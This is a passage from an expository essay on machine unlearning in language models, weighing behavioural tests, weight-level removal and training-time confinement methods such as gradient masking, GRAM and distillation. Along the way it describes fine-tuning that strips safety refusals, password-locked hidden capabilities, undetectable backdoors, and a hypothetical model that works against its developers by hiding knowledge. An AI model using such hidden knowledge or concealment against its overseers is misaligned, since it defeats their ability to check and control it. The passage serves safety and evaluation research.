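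A low score is informative only if the evaluators tried hard enough to raise it. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker in the risk model. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but if it is a state, the evaluators should give the model tools such as a web browser, write software that lets it act as an agent, and fine-tune it. Ideally, they continue until no known technique would predictably produce another large improvement.

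Even then, attackers may have something the evaluators lack. A state might hold a private database of software flaws to train on. The template deals with this through a safety margin: the developer sets the threshold low enough that some improvement after release would still not make the model dangerous. If $m$ is the measured score, $g$ the most that better elicitation could add and $T$ the score at which the model becomes dangerous, the argument needs

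$$m+g<T.$$

The evaluators measure $m$ but have to estimate $g$ and $T$. Goemans and colleagues use qualitative risk thresholds because they think nobody can yet evaluate quantitative ones reliably.

Goemans and colleagues did not write their template for unlearned models. They define inability as being unable to do something "even absent any safeguards". If unlearning has only suppressed a capability, the suppression is itself a safeguard, and a proper test of inability would have to lift it first. A developer who tests the model with the suppression in place is making what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, that the system can't cause harm given its existing safeguards. That argument may be good for a model behind an API, but it depends on the safeguard continuing to work.

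### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so it could not rely on limiting access to the model. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Its researchers therefore acted as attackers and fine-tuned a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

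The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect relevant training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One round of it brought refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with little damage to general ability. They then trained the model further to improve its performance in each field.

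The biology results show that a quiz can mislead. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the experts, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had improved. On questions about finding errors in laboratory protocols, it remained below the experts despite training aimed at that weakness.

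Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High" capability, to judge whether these scores indicated danger. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average.

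The extra training made little difference in computer security. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where a model had to chain many steps together, every model scored zero without hints. Other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They note that an attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. Whether the model can do the task in practice depends on how many failures the attacker can tolerate.

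OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues see a danger in this argument, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

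The study is much stronger evidence than a failed quiz, but it has gaps. Its conclusion relies on the earlier judgment about o3. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum ability because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so an attacker who has such documents might do better.

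### When attackers, access or methods change

The most obvious objection to the behavioural view is that attackers adapt, and testers can't anticipate everything they will try. Its defenders can reply by making narrower claims. No one can show that no prompt works, but others can check and extend a claim such as "2,500 steps of this algorithm failed on these questions". A company that hosts its model can also respond to attacks it didn't anticipate. The template of Goemans and colleagues includes monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response, and that companies have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

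A null result obtained through an API gives almost no assurance against someone who has published or stolen weights and can fine-tune them. A developer worried about theft could run a test like OpenAI's on a model it never intends to release, and state a separate conclusion about that risk. It would still need to update the attacker's assumed budget regularly, because nobody can recall a stolen or published copy, and the same money will probably buy more computing in a few years.

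Elicitation also improves after release, even if the attackers and their access stay the same. The usual response is to repeat the tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in other industries, a safety case covers a given use in a given environment and remains a working document from the start of development until the system is retired. By the same approach, a finding that an AI model lacks a capability would include the date of the test, the level of access and the budget. Retesting is more useful for a hosted model, which the company can repair or withdraw, than for one whose weights have been published, because a bad result then comes too late to prevent the release.

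Of these replies, safety margins transfer least well to unlearning. They suit abilities that improve in small steps, as gpt-oss's computer security skills did. A ten-point margin there would have covered the gain from every extra method that Wallace and colleagues tried. But suppressed abilities can return all at once, as the jump from zero to above expert level in biology partly illustrates. After RMU, Yi-34B scored 30.7% on the WMDP biology questions. If an attacker could undo RMU completely, the score would return to 75.3%, so $g$ would be about 45 points. A developer who can't rule this out at a given access level should compare the threshold with the original model's score, so unlearning adds nothing to the margin.

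## The view that a capability is gone only when the weights no longer hold it

If one successful attack can bring back a whole capability, the model arguably had it all along. On this stricter view, a model loses a capability only when it is removed from the weights, not when it is suppressed, however well the model resists today's tests.

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argues for this standard in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. Earlier researchers had mostly judged unlearning by whether probes and jailbreaks failed, but a new jailbreak can still extract bioweapons information from a model that had supposedly lost it. If the information is not in the weights, no future attack can extract it from them. An attacker could then get it only from the prompt, from training data the attacker adds, or from the model's reasoning about other things it knows.

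Roger also considers the model itself a possible adversary. On the behavioural view, the adversary is an outsider typing prompts, but a model that worked against its developers could use knowledge in its own planning without revealing it to a user. A model that knows no biology would find it hard to threaten people with a bioweapon, even if it tried. Roger would therefore remove virology and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. None of the methods that he and Aghyad Deeb tested by retraining came close to removing information from the weights.

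A comment under Roger's post describes a hypothetical model that recalls hazardous information only when the prompt contains a secret password. Nobody without the password can get the information out, even by retraining the weights. On the behavioural view, the capability is gone for everyone who lacks the password, but on Roger's view the model still has it. Such a model would need a defence against retraining that attackers can't break, and Roger knew of none.

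The meaning of "hold" is less clear. Another commenter imagined a magic scalpel that cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, leaving a hole so exact that a little retraining would fill it. Roger replied that such a hole might itself reveal the information. For example, if someone replaced every fact in the books with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could swap the answers back.

### Indistinguishable from a model that never learned

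The formal version of the standard avoids defining "hold" by comparing the unlearned model with the never-trained reference. Training is partly random because the order of the examples varies, so the same data can produce many different references. The standard therefore compares the probability distribution of unlearned models with that of references, and unlearning is exact if the two are identical. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), an early paper on forgetting in neural networks, distinguished its definition of forgetting from merely obfuscating the activations, which is close to what RMU later did.

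Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for a large model, so *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) allowed some tolerance. The idea comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Let $\Theta'$ be the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ a reference trained only on the retain set. As Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, state the condition, every set $S$ of possible models must satisfy

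$$\Pr[\Theta'\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\Theta_R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta'\in S]+\delta.$$

This means that for any property a model might have, the probability that an unlearned model has it is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that a model trained without the forget set has it, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The same bound holds with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, a property found in 1% of models trained without the forget set can appear in at most about 1.1% of unlearned models.

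The property can be "this jailbreak extracts the recipe" or "a hundred steps of retraining bring the knowledge back", or it can involve an attack that nobody has invented yet. Under this definition, Roger's claim means precisely that every attack works about as often on the unlearned model as on a model that never saw the material. An attack may still succeed, because it may also work on the model that never saw the material.

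The guarantee is this broad only if the inequality applies to the weights. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) applies it to a model's output for a given input. A model that only suppressed the knowledge could meet that version if its answers were close enough to the reference model's, as the answers of Kaleem's suppressed models nearly were. The output version does not protect against someone who reads the activations or retrains the model.

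### A guessing game

It is hard to prove that an unlearning method meets the condition. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) note in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that nobody knew of a method with such a proof except for convex models, a mathematically simple class that excludes neural networks. They propose estimating a method's success with the kind of game that cryptographers use to define the security of an encryption scheme.

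In the game, a dataset is randomly split into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. A challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An adversary receives the unlearned model and some examples, all from either the forget set or the test set, and has to guess which set they came from. If unlearning worked, the adversary can't use the model to distinguish examples the model was trained on from examples it never saw.

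The adversary's advantage is

$$\text{Adv}=\big|\Pr(\text{says "forget"}\mid\text{forget set})-\Pr(\text{says "forget"}\mid\text{test set})\big|,$$

where each probability is an average over all possible splits. The quality of an unlearning method is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve.

Averaging over all splits makes every adversary's advantage exactly zero against a model retrained from scratch, which was trained on neither the forget set nor the test set. For example, an adversary that labels every blurry photograph "forget" would look skilled on a single split with more blurry photographs in the forget set. Over all splits, each photograph lands in the two sets equally often, so this bias cancels. The usual attack scores lack this property and can rank retraining below a method that needs less computation. Running all the splits would take far too long,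 so Tu and colleagues use one split and a second with the forget and test sets swapped, which also keeps the advantage against retraining at zero.

Tu and colleagues tried the game on image classifiers that had to forget 10% of their training images. Retraining scored 0.993, and the best method that needs less computation scored 0.888. However, a model that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587, and two methods that change only the last layer scored slightly lower. They attribute the unchanged model's high score partly to weak attacks. The score should be measured against the best possible adversary, but testers can use only the ones they have. A high score is therefore another null result, and it is weak evidence of forgetting if the attacks are not sensitive.

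Tu and colleagues also prove that a method meeting the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ condition limits the advantage to

$$2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right).$$

An advantage can never exceed 1, so for small $\delta$ this limit is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.1. The experiments confirm that quality falls as $\varepsilon$ rises, but they don't test the limit because they used $\varepsilon$ values of 50 and more.

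### Recognising an unlearned model

Do current methods leave a model that looks as if it had never learned the material? Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, provide indirect evidence. They used RMU and NPO to unlearn the WMDP material from four chat models with between 7 and 34 billion weights. They then trained a classifier to tell the answers of each unlearned model from those of its original, and tested it on answers to new prompts. The smallest and largest models gave these accuracies, where 50% is chance:

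| Model and method | WMDP questions | MMLU questions | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Yi-34B, NPO | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

RMU left a trace in Zephyr's activations even where it left almost none in the text. When Chen and colleagues gave a classifier the model's final activations on MMLU questions instead of its answers, the classifier's accuracy at detecting the trace rose above 90%.

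The comparison uses the original model rather than a reference model that never trained on the removed material, which limits what it can show. A model that never learned virology should answer virology questions differently from one that did, so high accuracy in the WMDP column is compatible with perfect removal. The style of the answers is stronger evidence against perfect removal. Asked about a plague attack, Yi-34B after RMU produced broken fragments and repeated the word "Answer", whereas a model that had never read about plague would probably have made a fluent guess. The NPO results on ordinary chat also suggest changes far beyond the forget set. But any further training may leave a recognisable mark, and only a comparison with reference models could show how much of the mark found here is due to unlearning.

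A model can show traces of unlearning without retaining the knowledge. If a developer destroyed a model's virology knowledge so crudely that it babbled whenever the subject came up, the model would fail the indistinguishability test but still be useless to an attacker. Indistinguishability is therefore a stricter requirement than absence of the knowledge. A developer who cares only about dangerous knowledge needs the inequality to hold only for properties that amount to recovering it. However, Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could infer from the traces that there is something worth looking for.

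### Erasure law and published weights

Privacy law gives developers a practical reason to care about the weights. Article 17 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, answered questions from the Irish regulator about AI models. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

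Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting the data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Measures that act on a model's outputs may make the data harder to obtain through queries without making it harder to extract directly. The EDPB also tells regulators that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks, which is close to Roger's argument. The company must demonstrate compliance, and a regulator that can't confirm that the measures were effective may conclude that it has failed to do so.

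A company gains a lot by showing that running the model involves no personal data. The GDPR then does not apply to running it, and earlier unlawful training should not affect this. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for more evidence than a test in which the model's answers revealed no personal data.

Still, the opinion doesn't require complete absence. It considers the means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account their cost, the time they take and the available technology. It also allows that a model open only to employees may need different testing from a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods. This is the behavioural view with generous assumptions about what an attacker can do. For published weights, the two views nearly agree in practice, because those assumptions have to cover almost any attack.

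In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that lawyers are still debating whether the right to erasure in Article 17 covers trained models, though researchers often assume it does. In 2019 the EU's highest court accepted a form of suppression when it let Google meet erasure requests by removing links from the search results it showed in Europe, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Suppression probably wouldn't satisfy a law that explicitly required a company to remove training data. Bogen and colleagues add that a company can't rely on an output filter if it publishes a model's weights, because whoever downloads the model decides whether to run one.

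### Removing data without removing the capability

The formal standard guarantees that an unlearned model resembles the reference. It says nothing about what the reference can do.

CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data did not include Disney's own drawings of Mickey Mouse, so it is in effect a never-trained reference for those drawings. Yet it can produce a recognisable Mickey, because the data did include people's personal photographs of him, for example from Disney World. A company that retrained its model without the copyrighted drawings could therefore remove that data perfectly and still leave the model able to produce Mickey.

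It is hard even to define the forget set for dangerous knowledge. A developer can delete a document, but "how to synthesise a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model may assemble from many harmless documents. Bogen and colleagues note that the high-school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. A model could still derive them if a developer deleted only the obviously dangerous texts, but deleting high-school chemistry as well would ruin the model for students. Multi-step questions work in a similar way when they lead a model to a forgotten fact through facts it kept.

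Tu and colleagues' guessing game has this limitation too. They trained some classifiers with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one picture. With $\varepsilon=50$, such a classifier scored 0.972 without any unlearning. It had still learned to classify from the pictures it was meant to forget, but the adversaries could barely tell which pictures those were. The game tests whether adversaries can tell which examples the model learned from, and general skill gives them little evidence of this because it helps equally with examples the model never saw.

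Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe another way a capability can survive, which is that a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. In their example, a model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer removes the tiger concept perfectly but has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model needs them to recognize zebras. A user then defines a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. Even exact unlearning can't prevent this, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also have to filter what goes into and comes out of a model.

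They argue from examples, not experiments, and their argument is weaker the more the user has to supply. If the user must paste in a complete laboratory protocol, little has come from the model's weights and the removal has worked, but a user who only has to define a forbidden word has lost nothing. Bogen and colleagues describe a troubling case in between, in which a user already has a recipe but can't follow it until the model explains the difficult parts.

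Yoon, Jun and No would say that none of this counts against unlearning, properly understood. They want to reserve the term for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified forget set. If the same fact can be learned from the remaining data, the retrained model will learn it, and the unlearned model should retain it. Keeping the model from ever stating that fact is a different task, which calls for something like suppression or refusal training. By their definition, WMDP measures the suppression of a capability rather than unlearning.

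Their definition also requires the model to lose abilities it gained from the data being unlearned. Suppose a company trained a model on worked mathematical solutions that it had copied from another company's AI without permission, and it now has to unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in the copied set and still be just as good at mathematics. If the copied solutions made it good, it has to become worse. Yoon and colleagues call such an ability a derived capability and propose testing for it with new problems that don't come from the forget set. The score is meaningful only when compared with the reference's. If the unlearned model does better than the reference, some influence of the copied data remains, and if it does worse, the unlearning has removed too much.

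Yoon and colleagues would also run a relearning test on both the unlearned model and the reference. If the lost ability returns in the unlearned model but not in the reference, the forget set still had a latent influence on the unlearned model. Poisoned training data, which an attacker has planted to cause a specific misbehaviour, allow a particularly clear test, because unlearning the data should also remove the misbehaviour. They cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to remove it. If a full reference is too expensive, they suggest a substitute, such as a version of the model saved before it saw the forget set, or a retraining study on a smaller model.

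These tests can show that a developer has removed the influence of some data. A developer worried about weapons would also have to test whether the reference model can help an attacker. If it can, then a model that matches it perfectly can too, and the forget set was too small.

This leaves open whether weights "hold" something that the model could work out. The strict standard is clearest for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no amount of reasoning will recover. Roger thinks that much of virology is also very hard to rediscover from scratch, but he expects that a model with enough thinking time could rediscover other things, such as known types of software flaw or strategies of persuasion. For those, he would remove the knowledge and also monitor the model's written reasoning. He accepts that models will be able to rediscover more as they improve, so deleting the same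 facts might disable one model but only slow down its successor.

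## The view that only the way a model was trained can settle the question

A third view is that only knowledge of how a model was trained can settle whether it has lost something. For example, a never-trained reference lacks the forget set because its developer left that material out of training, and nobody has to test the model to know this. Someone who has only the finished model can only keep collecting null results, but someone who knows which text changed which weights has a separate reason to expect the knowledge to be present or absent.

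*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a model's training history can matter even when its behaviour doesn't reveal it. Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference on text in both languages, until the two gave almost the same probabilities for the next token. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean, but when they retrained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the reference did. A network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the reference in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

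A relearning test detected this difference, so the experiment is evidence against output tests but not testing in general. A more general argument comes from research on deleting personal data.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can prove from a model's weights whether its developer trained it on a particular example, because training with or without that example could have produced the same weights.

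The argument depends on how training uses examples. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates the change to the weights that would lower the loss on each one, and applies the average of those changes. Two batches that produce the same average change therefore have the same effect on the weights.

Suppose a company has trained a model on photographs, and a woman asks the company to make the model unlearn hers. The company has a log of the training run, which lists the weights after every step and the batch that produced them. For each step that used her photograph, the company finds another batch in the rest of its data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and writes that batch into the log instead. Every step in the edited log still leads from one recorded set of weights to the next, within a small error, and no step uses her photograph, but the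 model's weights are the same as before.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that unlearning should not be defined as reaching weights that training without the example could have produced. The original model already meets that definition, so the company could do nothing and declare success. Showing a log would not prove that the company retrained the model either, since it could have forged the log. The company has to use a procedure that excludes the data and let an outsider verify that it did. Even with formal guarantees based on differential privacy, somebody still has to check that the company ran the method they cover.

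Substitute batches are easier to find when batches are large. Let $\bar g$ be the average change from a batch of $b$ examples, $\mu$ the average over all the examples that the company might have drawn, and $\sigma^2$ a measure of how much single examples vary. Then

$$P\big(\|\bar g-\mu\|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As $b$ grows, nearly every batch falls within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and any two that do are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Thudi and colleagues tried this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, a simple random search found substitute batches that produced weights within about 0.000001 of the recorded ones. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training data, the error stayed below 0.0001.

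### Examples and capabilities

The match is only approximate. An auditor has to tolerate some error because processors round numbers differently, but Thudi and colleagues don't say how much error to allow. They accept that a stricter check might catch their forgeries. Each forged step also starts from the recorded weights, which keeps errors from building up. Training a model on the substitute batches from the beginning might produce quite different weights.

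A bigger problem here is that the argument is about training examples, not capabilities. The theorem assumes that the substitutes come from the same distribution as the originals, as when other handwritten digits replace the one removed. To forge a log without any virology, a company would need batches on other subjects that change the weights in the same way as virology papers do, and the theorem gives no reason to expect such batches to exist. If they did, a model could learn virology from them, so the forget set should have included them.

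Two models with identical weights can do exactly the same things, whatever their training histories. A model's history is therefore only evidence of what it can do, and it is useful because nobody can yet reliably read a model's capabilities from its weights. In privacy cases, the history can also matter in itself, because the woman in the example may object to the company having used her photograph at all.

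*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can plant behaviours that no efficient test can find. If testers can only query the model, the proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. If they can read all the weights, the proof covers models trained by two specific methods and assumes that either certain lattice problems or the planted clique problem is hard. These results concern classifiers and deliberate sabotage, so they give no reason to think that ordinary unlearning hides knowledge this well. But they rule out a general guarantee that enough testing will find whatever is there.

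### Confining knowledge during training

Developers who accept this view can plan for removal before they train a model. The simplest way is data filtering, which removes unwanted material from the training data. But labelling so much text accurately is expensive, and the whole model learns from anything the filter misses. A company that wants to offer vetted laboratories a version with virology knowledge must also train a second model. Three recent methods are meant to avoid these problems by confining the knowledge to a known set of weights, which the developer can then delete.

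The first is selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons, which process each token separately. In their largest experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in every layer for the forget set. What happens next depends on the label of the text:

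- For text labelled as part of the forget set, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but only the reserved weights learn.
- For text labelled as safe, the software switches the reserved weights off, so that the others learn to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on the English Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which left out only articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. The method also slowed learning, which was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the computing.

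They then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the strictly filtered and masked models 350 each. The masked model may have taken slightly longer than the weakly filtered one because its general performance was weaker. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance, the two behaved alike in the later stages of retraining. These results are based on how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small to give meaningful answers to WMDP questions.

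### GRAM

In July 2026 AE Studio, a technology company, and Anthropic published a method that handles several subjects at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They add small groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer, with one module for each sensitive subject. A virology paper passes through the shared weights and the virology module, and the module always learns from it. General text trains the shared weights and occasionally a randomly chosen module, so the model learns to work with modules on or off. To remove virology, the developer deletes its module. With four modules, a single training run gives sixteen combinations of subjects.

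Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the shared weights are frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the main experiments, however, these weights also learned from 30% of the sensitive batches in the smallest model and 50% in the larger ones. This is a deliberate compromise. In tests on the smallest model, letting the shared weights learn from every sensitive batch improved general performance, but retraining then restored the deleted topics almost completely.

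Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio. A score of 0.8 means it predicts text as well as an ordinary model did 80% of the way through training. Their smallest model had 26 million weights and was trained on children's stories, with four story topics to forget. They compared it with models made using data filtering and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads the text to be forgotten.

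| Method | Other stories | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models score 0.78 on topics left out of their training data, because a story about aliens, for example, is mostly ordinary English. A tester who expected a score near zero would wrongly conclude that filtering had failed.

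Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, both before and after retraining, while retraining mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens on each subject, around 1% of what an ordinary model had seen. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

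GRAM continued to match filtering in models of up to five billion weights, although the results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. As models grew, those without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

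### Natively unlearnable models

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models, called NULLs, that allow millions of separate removals. Each model has a shared backbone of neurons that learns from all text, and a pool of extra neurons called sinks. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, gets its own random selection of sinks. In the main experiment, every layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each of about six million articles used 100 of the sinks.

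Ghosal and colleagues use interference to explain why a fact ends up in the sinks even though the backbone learns from everything. If only one article mentions a fact, that article's sinks and the backbone both start to learn it. But every other article also changes the backbone, while relatively few change those sinks, so the sinks learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the fact well, training stops pushing the backbone to learn it, and later updates wear away what the backbone had learned. Facts that appear in many articles stay in the backbone.

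To test this, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with one billion weights and compared it with one retrained without the target articles. Switching off an article's sinks removed the facts that the retrained model lacked and kept the rest. NPO and gradient ascent, by contrast, damaged facts from related articles about as fast as the target facts.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on web pages and the seven Harry Potter novels, and another on the web pages alone. The second model was the reference that nobody had for the Llama 2 experiment. With the novels' sinks switched off, the first model matched the reference in predicting text from the books and in answering questions about them. Making it recite passages with GCG prompts was also about as hard. When they retrained it on part of the books, it learned about as slowly as the reference, whereas retraining reversed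 NPO within ten steps. Web pages often mention Harry Potter, so the reference probably knew something about him too, and matching it means losing what the model could learn only from the novels.

In these tests, Ghosal and colleagues used the sinks of the most similar other source and deleted nothing, so the weights still held the novels. By the strict standard this is suppression, and anyone with the weights who knew the selection could switch the knowledge back on. A developer can remove the knowledge permanently by setting the novels' sinks to zero, but other sources use the same neurons. Each article uses one eightieth of the pool, so zeroing the sinks of 80 articles would destroy about 63% of the pool.

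The design also works better for unique facts than for dangerous capabilities. If a hundred papers explain the same laboratory technique and each counts as a separate source, the model will tend to store the technique in the backbone, where no switch can turn it off. To prevent this, a developer would have to group those papers into one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling requests that don't match a predefined source is an open problem.

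### Copying only the outputs

The methods so far require a developer to plan before training. Lee and colleagues' method works on a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which may only suppress the knowledge. They then use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, in this case its probabilities for the next token. The new model starts with random weights and never receives the old ones, so knowledge that is stored in the old weights but does not show in the outputs is less likely to transfer.

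Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU and MaxEnt. In every case the new model relearned the lost ability more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from copying a model that had unlearned multiplication and division with RMU. The RMU model still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt model, and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 80%. The new model can learn whatever the unlearned model's outputs still reveal. It is also trained on the probabilities of all possible tokens, which could reveal more than the answers do.

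Training a fresh network this way costs about as much as training the original. Companies often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, to make them cheaper to run, and could do the unlearning first. Lee and colleagues also offer a cheaper version, in which the new model starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

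Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N$ for random noise. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest settings, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method took 60–80% as much computing as that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

The results were weaker on WMDP with Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. The method made relearning slower but lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too briefly, on text amounting to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. They also used a fairly small $\alpha$ of 0.25, which left much of the old model in place, so the argument that the new model never received the old weights doesn't apply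 to this version.

### Mislabelled text and leaks between modules

All the methods that confine knowledge during training depend on labels, and labels are often wrong. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The remaining weights had, in effect, learned from less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

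The likely reason is an effect researchers call absorption. Once labelled text has made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts those same weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights. Leakage fell as their models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish and English share few words, so separating them may be easier than separating virology from medicine.

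Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage when they removed half the labels from their more realistic data. The compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. But they removed the labels at random, and they list less random errors as an open question. A real classifier probably misses the same kinds of document consistently. If it never labels virology discussed in veterinary case reports, for instance, the virology module may not learn to absorb that material.

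Knowledge can also end up in the wrong module. In GRAM, every module learns from unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues infer from their results that the relevant module learns most. But they tested the half-labelled model only with all four modules deleted, so they could not have detected virology knowledge in the cybersecurity module. A customer with access to cybersecurity but not virology might still get some of that knowledge.

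### What a known mechanism adds

Researchers have judged all these methods by how badly the models predict text and how slowly they relearn it. People who hold this view distrust tests of these kinds, and a good score means only that another test has failed to find the capability.

A defender can reply that a null result justifies more confidence in removal when there was already good reason to expect removal. The earlier tester, who started at nine to one against removal, ended up only 53% confident. If the training procedure justifies starting at three to one in favour, Bayes' rule gives 97% after the same null result. The relearning tests were also able to detect suppressed knowledge, since the retraining that made little headway against masking, GRAM and NULLs quickly undid RMU, MaxEnt and NPO.

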